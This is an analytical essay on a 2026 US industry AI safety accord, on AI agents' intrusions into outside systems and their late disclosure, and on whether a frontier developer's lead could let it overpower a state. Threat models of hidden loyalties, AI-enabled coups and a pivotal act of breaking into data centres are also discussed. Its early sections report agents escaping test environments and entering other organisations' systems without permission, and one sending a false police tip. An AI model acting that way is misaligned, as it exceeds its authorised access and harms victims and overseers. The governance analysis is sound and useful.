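The accord's promise about hacking followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. One was OpenAI's break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. According to Görgen, another OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. Around the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

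Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions into the US government's websites, which OpenAI had not noticed. OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. It left the case off a list of incidents it published days later. It also admitted to a further intrusion on 20 September, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

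On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its new models adequately during testing. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees named Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, as the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

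Nothing suggests that any company wanted its agents to break into these systems, so the incidents are not examples of narrow ends. But they show how much the public depends on a developer to find out what its models have done and to admit it. The accord would help with detection, because an outside auditor might well have noticed the poor monitoring that OpenAI's staff complained about, but it does not require a company to tell a victim or a government anything.

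The incidents put pressure on the administration five weeks before the midterm elections, when many voters were also angry about data centres. On the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to make safety reviews mandatory. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", and told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He did not say who would sit on the board or what powers it would have.

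### Zuckerberg's draft

The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported this. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and that Huang gathered support for it among the guests. Five people familiar with the meeting told Politico much the same, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch where the chief executives agreed to it.

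The signatories did not all want the same thing. Zuckerberg called the accord something "the whole industry could come to", which helps explain why it is so undemanding. Huang's statement that "safety is how trust is earned" commits Nvidia to very little. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down frontier development, stressed that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He had had dinner alone with Trump two days earlier, and the day before the signing he gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

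OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been planning an industry body since July, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, and it would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the labs would have to create it without the government. It is unclear whether the body will operate separately from the accord.

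Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. The accord therefore seems to have been voluntary in practice, at least for companies that mainly supply computing power. A frontier developer might have found it harder to refuse, given what the government had done to Anthropic in June.

### Auditors, evaluators and a demand from the White House

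Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that supervises the accord. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days to advise on AI policy, and it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models.

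Scott Kupor, another vice chair, argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date because the technology changes so fast. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that he and other officials expect securities law to do some of a regulator's work. For example, an auditor might warn a board in writing that a model keeps escaping its test environment, and the company might then tell investors that its controls are sound. Investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue, and the warning would be strong evidence that the board knew.

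This is a real incentive, but it protects people who buy shares, not others who may be harmed, such as a hospital whose records an agent has copied. Companies can also reduce the legal risk by disclosing dangers in advance, without making their models any safer. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages of its leaked draft prospectus to risks, including catastrophic ones, so its shareholders would find it hard to claim that it hadn't warned them.

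In October the administration went further than the accord. Anthropic had disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and the task force warned that this process "is not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call the statement "a striking assertion of federal authority" so soon after Trump had approved a voluntary system. It is unclear which law would let the government punish a company that failed to report an incident. The warning may work even without such a law, because after the events of June a developer would probably not want to test the government's power.

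Two developers have also made their own arrangements with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

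OpenAI described agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power, since examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Even so, the public should learn more from these agreements than from the accord, because nobody has to publish an accord audit. Transluce found intrusions that OpenAI had missed, which is a good reason to want such people inside the company.

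How much outsiders learn about augmentation from the agreements depends on the exceptions. It would be most useful for them to know whether a developer has an internal model much stronger than anything on sale, and what the developer is using it for, but a company could plausibly call both confidential. Delaying publication could matter as much as redacting information, because the company could keep using the model while the evaluators waited.

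### Plans to share the money

In the same weeks, the owners of three AI companies proposed ways to share their expected wealth with the public. VandeHei and Allen compare the owners' power to shape society with that of the robber barons, the American industrialists of the late nineteenth century. They note that the government has since mostly decided such matters through regulation, taxes and public spending.

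Shortly before its listing, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. At the closing price on the first day of trading, those shares would be worth about $85 billion. Earlier pledges by founders and employees bring the total meant for the public good to roughly 20% of the company's shares.

Musk urged Anthropic to give shares "directly to the public" instead, and on 19 October he promised every American child one share of SpaceX in 2027. The gift would cost $10.5 billion at the share price at the time. He called it the "first of many" but did not explain how it would work. In July, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband had pledged about $320 million in company shares to two million children through Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts created by the government.

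Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which might pay Americans a regular dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does for its residents. The stake would be worth about $70 billion at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in late September. The plan is preliminary and would probably need Congress's approval.

These people are offering to give away their own property, or their companies', and rich donors do not usually need a vote before they give. Congress can still tax them. Their plans do not serve narrow ends either, because most of the benefit would go to people outside the companies. But a few owners would decide questions that normally belong in a public budget, such as how much to redistribute and to whom. Musk's plan leaves out adults who lose their jobs to AI, and all three plans let the owners decide when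 to start. Only Altman's would probably require a vote by elected representatives.

The gifts would hardly change who controls the companies, since Anthropic's founders, Musk and OpenAI's foundation would keep their current voting rights. But a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would profit when the company did well, which is awkward because the government also decides how strictly to regulate it.

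### Strong companies or a willing president

One explanation of the accord is that the companies wrote their own rules because they were too powerful for the government to impose any. Zuckerberg's role is the best evidence for this. He wrote the draft within days of a dinner conversation, and the final version requires little of Meta beyond what a careful company would do anyway. He had also reportedly phoned Trump earlier in September about a proposed AI regulator. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run both versions then under consideration.

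This evidence shows that the companies had excellent access to the president. Showing that they overpowered him would require evidence that he had wanted something stricter and gave way. Trump had pushed back on calls for new safety rules, and his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Zuckerberg seems to have given Trump a text for a policy Trump already favoured.

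Some people in the administration wanted more oversight. Curi reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for measures including the voluntary review of new models before release. Michael and Trump's adviser David Sacks worried that oversight would slow development or reduce competition. The companies may have influenced this argument among the president's own people, but no published account shows that they decided it.

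The companies' disagreements also suggest that strength did not decide the outcome. Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars and its chief executive had just dined with the president, yet it got a one-page pledge and no law on catastrophic risks. Unlike Anthropic, Meta had a proposal that Trump already liked, and it got roughly the accord it had drafted, even though its models are less prominent.

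The other explanation is that Trump chose self-regulation and could end it whenever he liked. The "not optional" statement supports this, as do the December deadlines and, above all, the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. None of the six companies has comparable power over him. They could refuse to cooperate, but the Pentagon dispute showed that rivals quickly take the business of a company that refuses.

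This explanation fits the evidence better. But ending the accord would be much easier than replacing it. Trump could withdraw his support in a single post, while a working regulator would need inspectors who understand frontier models, and lasting penalties would probably require an act of Congress. Meanwhile, the companies and the auditors they hire will accumulate most of the detailed knowledge of what goes wrong, so a later regulator would have to start by asking them for it. As a result, the president's successors could find it hard to undo the self-regulation he chose.

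His power to intervene also protects the public only if he wants to use it. He has already used it against a company he disliked, but he might not intervene against a developer whose internal model was useful to the White House. Neither the auditors nor the board committees have to tell anyone outside the company about such an arrangement.

A demand that all six companies dislike would show more clearly whether they or the government hold more power, and the October order to report incidents may be the closest example so far. If the companies report the next embarrassing break-in to the government within days, the order has changed their behaviour. If a victim or an independent lab reveals it first, as happened with the American government websites, the companies are still deciding what officials learn.

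## A company with a few months' lead: could it overpower a state?

In June 2026 the US government overruled a leading AI developer in one evening. A week earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, had argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a developer slightly ahead of its rivals could within months become stronger than the state that regulates it.

She begins by predicting that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software companies already use it to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and every army may come to need it against other automated armies. A state would then be safe only while its AI was about as good as any opponent's.

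At present no company could exploit this, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Cotra thinks a gap of the same length will matter far more once AI systems do most AI research. In a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines "AI research parity" as the point when losing its AI systems would slow a developer's research more than losing all its human researchers. The developer would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. Better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI, a loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

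A company that reached parity a few months before its competitors could soon have systems far beyond theirs. Neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI could then defend anyone against those systems, so if the company were Anthropic, people's only protection against Claude would be Claude itself.

Cotra sees two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would have no other adequate supplier. If the company had trained the AI to put the chief executive's orders above the legal chain of command, the AI systems throughout the government would in effect be double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and have it develop weapons that threaten the US military.

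Both possibilities depend on how fast capability rises after parity. Cotra describes the disagreement about this in another post on Planned Obsolescence. Those who expect a fast rise think automated research would produce vastly superhuman AI within months, and soon afterwards technology that people would have needed centuries to develop. Others think machines would first have to take over physical work such as making chips, which would take years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely keep it from slowing down. A six-month lead could therefore be equivalent to centuries of weapons development, or it could give a company almost no advantage.

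### Power without people who can refuse

A strong model alone doesn't put anyone in charge of a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a strong model could lead to that control.

Coups have always needed people to carry them out. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters who command a tenth of an army can succeed if the other soldiers believe that everyone else has already joined the coup. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution, so hardly anyone attempts a coup. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which advanced AI could weaken this protection.

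Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. People can resist orders, as when a clerk deliberately loses a file or a soldier refuses to fire, but AI systems trained to obey one person would not. Heads of state are in the best position to demand such loyalty, since they often command the armed forces already and can cite an emergency to justify it.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its buyer while serving somebody else. The danger comes mainly from the developer's own leaders. If internal models did most of the company's research, they could pass the loyalty on to later models, and a government might eventually install one without knowing. When the report came out in 2025, creating a hidden loyalty would have taken a lot of human work and been hard to keep secret. A large lead would make the loyalty easier to hide, because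 the company under suspicion would also have the best tools for detecting it.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the strongest capabilities in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. Developers already have sole access to each model before its release. Access could also narrow inside the company if executives restricted their staff's use on safety grounds but exempted themselves, or if AI replaced the researchers who now need these models for their work. Of the three dangers, only this one results directly from a lead, and it does not depend on government purchases.

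### Elections that decide less

A small group might not need a coup to take control of a state. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, follows an invented company called Apex AI, whose models match people at AI research in 2029. The US government merges the country's AI development under one council, where Apex gets three of nine seats and supplies the AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems from Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, so the executives have no need to seize control openly, though they could.

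In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes what citizens might see. Elections still take place, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Courts could also survive, but their rulings would come too late to change anything important.

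Hadshar's explanation is that most people would lose their bargaining power. Governments need healthy workers who pay taxes, and workers can strike. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have much weaker selfish reasons to care what voters wanted. Voters might also struggle to notice the change, because they would get their news and advice from AI built by the same companies.

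Hadshar's interviewer, Qureshi, found it hard to believe that people who had campaigned for decades to win political power would let themselves lose it. That doubt seems reasonable for the next few years at least. In the 2026 midterms, American voters rejected most of the candidates whom AI groups supported in close races. Hadshar also says she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving now. Her scenario requires far more of the economy to be automated than Cotra's does, but it does not require one company to be well ahead, and hardly anyone has to break the law.

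### What three months are worth

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why Cotra thinks a short lead could become so important. Suppose one figure could measure a company's capability, such as the amount of useful research its AI systems do in a day, and a second company follows exactly the same path three months later.

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is 2^(lead/doubling time). This ratio stays constant, so a short lead becomes more valuable only if growth speeds up.

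A standard way to describe growth that speeds up is y = 1/(T - t), where y is the leader's capability, t is the time in months and T is the time at which the formula becomes infinite. The follower is three months behind, so its capability is 1/(T - t + 3). The leader is therefore 1 + 3/(T - t) times as capable as the follower, and this ratio rises as t approaches T.

| Assumed growth | Calculation | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
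|---|---|---|
| Doubles every nine months | 2^(3/9) | 1.26 times |
| Doubles every month | 2^(3/1) | 8 times |
| Speeds up, nine months before the leader's limit | (9 + 3)/9 | 1.33 times |
| Speeds up, one month before the leader's limit | (1 + 3)/1 | 4 times |

The lead is three months in every row, but when growth speeds up, the ratio triples in eight months.

The formula becomes absurd near the limit. It gives the leader a thousandfold advantage about two hours before the end, but by then a real company would have run short of chips, electricity or time to finish experiments. With steady growth, a three-month lead would give a thousandfold advantage only if capability doubled about every nine days. Cotra's argument therefore requires very fast growth, but not infinite growth.

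An eightfold advantage in research also doesn't give a company an eightfold advantage in power. It might decide a race to find one software flaw but be no help in getting through a locked door. The follower reaches the leader's present level three months later, so the leader has to use that time to gain a more lasting advantage. Forethought suggests that the leader might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them.

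### How a starting advantage multiplies a lead

The calculation treats the two companies as identical except for their dates. In practice, a start-up with a three-month lead would be much less dangerous than a large developer with the same lead, because the large developer could do more with it.

The number of AI workers a company can run depends on its compute. If the leader's systems were 1.26 times as productive as its rival's and it had four times as many chips, it could get about five times as much work done. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or even billions of AI workers, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Owning the chips is safer than renting them, but the owner's right to take back rented chips on 90 days' notice would hardly restrain a company that needed them for only three months.

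Money would also become more useful. Hadshar points out that today a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills, and large organisations become inefficient as they grow. AI systems can be copied, so a company could turn cash into labour almost as fast as it could obtain chips.

Government contracts matter most for Cotra's double agents. A company whose models already run inside ministries and armed forces can deliver its next model as a routine upgrade, without having to persuade anyone to let it in. Officials who became suspicious would have to keep using the model while they looked for a replacement. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude, twice as long as the lead in the example.

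The company's political allies could help it by slowing the government's response. A legislator who would never support a takeover might still ask for another hearing, or argue that new rules would help China. If capability doubled every month, each month of delay would double what the company could do before anybody intervened. Delay takes only a few well-placed people, so campaign donations could buy it even if they failed to win elections.

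### The English East India Company

One company, the English East India Company, has already overpowered states. It started in 1600 with a royal charter to trade in Asia, and the Crown later allowed it to raise its own forces and mint money. It conquered Bengal in 1757 and took over tax collection there in 1765. By 1803 its private army had about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of the British army, according to historian William Dalrymple's essay in DT Next, *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. For much of the eighteenth century, its London headquarters had as few as 35 staff.

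The East India Company used its army against Indian rulers but never against Britain, where it relied on its influence in Parliament. Investigators found in 1693 that it had been buying influence with ministers and MPs, and it later switched to supporting friendly candidates. About 40% of MPs owned its shares, according to Dalrymple, and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point.

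Britain's attempts to control the company show how much these connections helped it. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces the struggle through the records of 16,740 company meetings. Parliament got its best opportunity in 1773, when the company had run out of money and needed a £1.4 million loan. Even then, the prime minister, Lord North, avoided the question of who owned Bengal, and the company kept a majority on the council of its new governor-general, Warren Hastings.

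In June 1782 Parliament called for Hastings's removal. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because he was fighting a war. A law of 1784 put government commissioners alongside the directors and banned wars of conquest, but Hastings went on fighting. His impeachment trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. The Crown took over the company's territories only in 1858, after a huge uprising in India. This was 85 years after the first law to restrain the company.

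Distance helped the company almost as much as its friends did. Sending a letter to India and getting a reply took ten months, long enough for a governor to start a war and make peace. Secrecy about an internal model could have a similar effect today, since a company might make the important decisions before its overseers knew there was anything to decide. As such models grow, even a short delay in reporting could be as serious as those ten months were.

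The two cases differ greatly, though. The company held powers that rulers then commonly shared with trading companies, but that no modern government would grant to an AI developer. Srivastava argues that Britain began to insist on the state's supreme authority partly because the company had started to claim its powers as a right of its own. The World's *Company and state* (2022) quotes her as saying that states faced companies as "sovereign rivals that could no longer be left unchecked". Many members of Parliament also profited from the company, while the people it harmed most lived in India and had no vote. Voters who feared a company in their own country would probably press for action much sooner.

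The company is therefore better evidence for Hadshar's version than for Cotra's. It resisted its own government's control for decades without threatening that government, but it took a century and a half to acquire a large territory. Parliament's best opportunity to restrain it came when it ran short of cash. An AI company might never run short if its models became as profitable as investors hope.

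### What a state could still do

The most obvious objection to Cotra is that a state has police, soldiers and control of the power grid. A data centre is a large building at a known address, and officials could seize it or cut off its electricity. A determined government can act fast. In 2020 Jack Ma, a co-founder of the technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. Within days the authorities stopped the record stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start.

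A government has to know about the danger before it can act, however, and many official procedures have fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the American drug regulator, which met to consider Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, which may be one reason for the delay. The June order against Anthropic came much faster, but it left the company's American staff free to use the models. If the police and army already depended on a company's AI, cutting off the power would also disable them.

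Nationalisation would go further than an emergency order. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought the government was much more likely to take over AI companies, partly or fully, than to lose to one. That seems right, given how easily it has pressured them so far. But a takeover would give officials exclusive access to the systems. Forethought warns that a single national project would have no equally capable rival to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and less commercial reason to share its best models. A national project could improve security and end the race between companies, so the risk might be worth taking, but a president could misuse it as easily as a chief executive could.

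Competition might also protect the state, but Cotra argues that rivals a few months behind may be too weak to help once growth speeds up. That depends heavily on how fast capability grows and how far behind the rivals are. If capability doubled every month and two rivals were only one month behind, each would have half the leader's capability, and together they could match it if they had enough chips and were willing to cooperate. An intelligence explosion might also stall and let rivals catch up. But they would not necessarily side with the state. *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, a 2026 opinion article in The Star, argues that several strong companies would compete for power with the state as well as with one another, which could make the contest more intense.

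Factories and laboratories may be harder for a company to speed up. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee draws on his reporting about self-driving cars and delivery robots, which took longer than people expected. His median estimate for AI that can sustain itself without people is 50 years, whereas Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster technological progress than Lee does, but they also expect it to be slower in fields that need long or expensive experiments.

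This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could secretly build an arsenal in a few months. It matters less for hacking, persuasion or political strategy, which need few new machines. It also matters less if the government itself buys the drones and robots and installs the company's AI in them.

Current models also struggle with open-ended research, where the problem is undefined and no quick test shows whether an answer is good. Cotra had accepted this before her June essay. She thought that if AI agents replaced everyone at AI companies, progress would probably stop within weeks, and she guessed that parity might be about four years away.

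That would only delay the danger, and models have improved considerably since. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Outsiders could get some warning by tracking how developers divide their research budgets between staff and compute, and how their researchers spend their time. A company close to parity would need its people less and less for the research itself.

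To overpower the United States on its own, a company would need very fast growth, rivals that stayed behind, and a government that missed or tolerated the danger while still controlling the electricity. That combination seems unlikely. A takeover through the government is harder to dismiss. The government could buy AI systems with hidden loyalties, or officials could share exclusive access to advanced systems with a company's leaders. In either case, the people who control the model would have the state's police, factories and power grid at their disposal.

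### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra considers the idea of keeping several developers at the same level, but she thinks a closer race leaves less time to make the systems safe, and that nobody knows how to keep companies exactly level. She is more interested in two rules that would both need an outside body to check that companies comply.

One rule would require a company to sell any model it uses internally. Governments, rivals and critics could then buy the same capability, so the company would no longer have exclusive access to it. They would also learn that the model existed. Few of the restraints on developers so far would do as much to limit augmentation.

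A rule requiring the company to sell its system would work better the sooner the sale had to happen. If capability doubled every month and the company could wait half a month before selling, it would still be about 1.4 times ahead of its customers. A three-month wait would restore its full eightfold advantage. The company could also keep most of its chips for its own work, charge a price that only a few customers could pay, or sell a version that refused the most useful requests. An effective rule would have to cover price, speed and the compute available to customers, which is a lot for a regulator to supervise.

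The rule would also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic would have had to either sell Mythos Preview, which is skilled at hacking, to everyone or stop using it. Some people would welcome that choice because it would discourage companies from building models too dangerous to sell. But rivals could use the models they bought to speed up their own research, so the rule might produce the closer race that Cotra wants to avoid.

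Forethought proposes a more selective approach than Cotra's rule, which seems better for the most dangerous capabilities. Companies would widely share AI that helps with strategy, but would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. Several government bodies would supervise military research, and auditors and employees would have access to the systems that do AI research. This is more complicated than Cotra's rule, and somebody has to choose the recipients, but it could prevent one group from having sole access to a capability without making it available to every criminal.

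### Making models obey the law

Cotra's other rule would require developers to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. A model that refused an illegal order would restore some of the protection that soldiers and civil servants now provide. Such refusals would be most useful against an open coup, where the order is plainly illegal.

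It would do much less to limit power that a company gains lawfully. A law-abiding model could plan a lobbying campaign, help buy up competitors or advise a party on which candidates to choose. Hadshar's scenario consists largely of such actions. Forethought notes that even training a hidden loyalty into a model might not be illegal, and recommends banning it separately.

The law can also be unclear in a crisis. If a president declared an emergency and a court ruled the declaration invalid, a model would need to decide which of them to obey. A rule that favoured the executive could help a president seize power, while one that required the model to do nothing might disable the army during a real attack. People facing the same dilemma reach different conclusions, which can slow down a bad order, but millions of copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

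In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar notes that audits for hidden loyalties could stop a company from seizing power, but could also remove a well-meaning company's way to disable its systems if a government misused them. A secret off switch would be dangerous because the public would have to trust whoever held it. It would be better for the company to refuse such uses openly in its contract, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how a government might respond.

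Checking compliance may be the hardest part. A model with a hidden loyalty could behave well in every test, so auditors would need the training data, the code and records of who had changed them. Forethought also wants several people to review each change and security controls that apply even to senior executives. Auditors would also need AI about as strong as the models they were examining, which Cotra's selling rule could help provide. The auditors would have to be in place before the company's lead began to grow, since three months is little time to hire a team, let alone win a dispute over access.

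## The proposal that one developer take a single decisive action

Cotra's rules would stop a developer from making private use of a lead. Some people who worry about AI have argued for nearly the opposite. They think a careful developer that gets ahead should use its AI for one limited task, such as preventing everyone else from building dangerous systems, and then stop. This is meant to benefit everyone rather than serve narrow ends.

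The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. Even if one company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and makes it safe, other companies will soon build their own, and one of them may be careless, so the danger remains until somebody stops them. Yudkowsky calls an action that stops them a pivotal act. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* describes such an act as difficult but able to significantly reduce the risk of human extinction.

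Yudkowsky's standard example is burning every GPU, the chips most AI developers use for training. He chose it to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that no gentle version exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other developer, and if there were an easy way to stop them, people could use it now. The act therefore needs a very capable system, which is the hardest kind to make safe. The developer also has to be ahead of the others, and its own government has to leave it alone for long enough. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about meeting these conditions.

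Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophes, expects a state to act. His *Narrow AI Nanny* assumes that nobody will find a way to make self-improving superintelligence safe, so it relies on narrow AI, which beats people at particular tasks such as code-breaking but lacks general intelligence. In his plan, a nuclear power's intelligence service uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other states, perhaps by locating all of a rival's nuclear weapons and learning how to disable them. The service then sets up a worldwide "AI police" to find and stop unauthorised AI research.

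Turchin chose an intelligence service because it already has money, secret data and an army behind it. He put the budget of the US National Security Agency at around $10 billion. Anthropic took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer could now match the agency's budget, but it would not have nuclear weapons behind it.

He calls this the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent but does not recommend it. He estimates that the advantage would last at most a year. A government that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and one that succeeded could become totalitarian or corrupt. He also thinks that anyone who took over the world this way would more likely be pursuing nationalistic or sectarian goals than trying to prevent dangerous AI, which weakens the case for the proposal.

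### Critch's reply

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that, if several projects went unchecked, at least one would probably go wrong. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first developer of AGI should therefore stop the others by force. Much of his argument is about the years before the developer acts, when it only intends to.

A company with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to sabotage competitors. They will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders in good faith, and as the company grows they will start to distrust colleagues who have doubts. Some will leave and reveal the plan, and rivals who learn that the company means to attack them will have a reason to hurry and take more risks. If the company gets its powerful system, staff who have waited years to use it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop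 them, and that pressure will impair their judgement during the company's most important decision.

OpenAI's founders fell out in 2017 over control of AGI, which did not yet exist, and this suggests that suspicion alone can do this kind of damage. Governments would have even more reason to be hostile. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* explains that whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly on power". A rival state could hardly risk waiting to see whether they would use it benevolently.

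Critch wants humanity to have ways of shutting down runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI developers to build or control them. A developer could instead show its most surprising results to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, written two months later, he suggests that several states and companies could each supply part of the solution, so that no single institution changes the whole world at once.

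One commenter answered that supporters of pivotal acts hold their view because they doubt that anyone can persuade the world's institutions to act, not because they have made a logical mistake. The commenter added that telling a worried developer that acting is the UN's job doesn't help if the UN isn't interested.

Yudkowsky objected that Critch's shared version sounded mild only because it was vague. A worldwide network that shuts down rogue AI needs somebody to monitor every computer and to use force against countries that refuse. He asked who would control it and whether this "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary".

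Events since then partly support both sides. The president issued the order on early access within two months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, so evidence from a developer can prompt officials to act, as Critch hoped. But compliance was voluntary, and developers are still building stronger models, which is roughly what the pessimists expected.

Yudkowsky's objection to Critch is a good one, but it doesn't show that a private enforcer would be safer than a shared one. The remaining options are frightening, and which of them seems acceptable depends heavily on how likely extinction is without them.

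### Why only a powerful group could try

A pivotal act would require the compute, government access and political allies that also make a short lead dangerous. A frontier developer has these resources, unlike a university team, whose project the police could quickly shut down.

These advantages are also why outsiders would doubt that the developer would stop after a single action. If it shut down all its competitors, no one could undercut its prices, and it would still have huge compute bills. Its leaders might have no interest in the profits, but their investors and suppliers would. Outsiders could more easily trust a poorer group, but such a group couldn't carry out the action.

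### An example: a five-year limit on training

Suppose a developer uses its model to limit AI training for five years. The model breaks into the management software of the world's large data centres and stops any training run above a set amount of computation. The developer promises to do nothing else with this access and to give it up when the five years end. The task has one rule and an end date, so it is about as limited as a pivotal act could be.

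But the limit could not stay the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. To keep blocking the same models, the developer would have to lower the limit just as fast:

limit after n years = starting limit / 3^n

After five years the limit would be 243 times lower. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train at the start would then take about 410 of the same chips for the same length of time. Methods might improve more slowly under the ban, because researchers could not run large experiments. But even if the requirement only halved each year, about 3,100 chips would be enough after five years. A rule that began with a few giant sites could therefore come to cover many ordinary companies and universities, and the developer would have to watch more people every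 year.

It is hard to see who could verify that the developer kept its promise. The owner of a data centre might notice that some jobs had failed, but not whether the model was also copying files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a future agreement between the United States and China to restrict the size of new training runs, which is much the same limit. Two governments that sign such an agreement can demand inspections of each other and withdraw if one cheats. In the example, nobody else has signed anything, so nobody has a right to inspect the developer even though it inspects everyone else.

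Few people could object in time. Inside the company, the chief executive might have made the decision alone. A foreign laboratory whose drug research the model blocked by mistake would have to complain to the company that blocked it. The developer's own government could object most effectively, because it could arrest the staff. But it might prefer to seize the model and keep the access, which would put the task under the control of a president who had never promised to limit it.

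When the five years were up, the developer would have a way into every large data centre and detailed knowledge of what their owners do. If it withdrew, others could start training dangerous models at once, with better chips and methods than before, so the developer would have an honest reason to ask for another five years. It could delete the model, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy.

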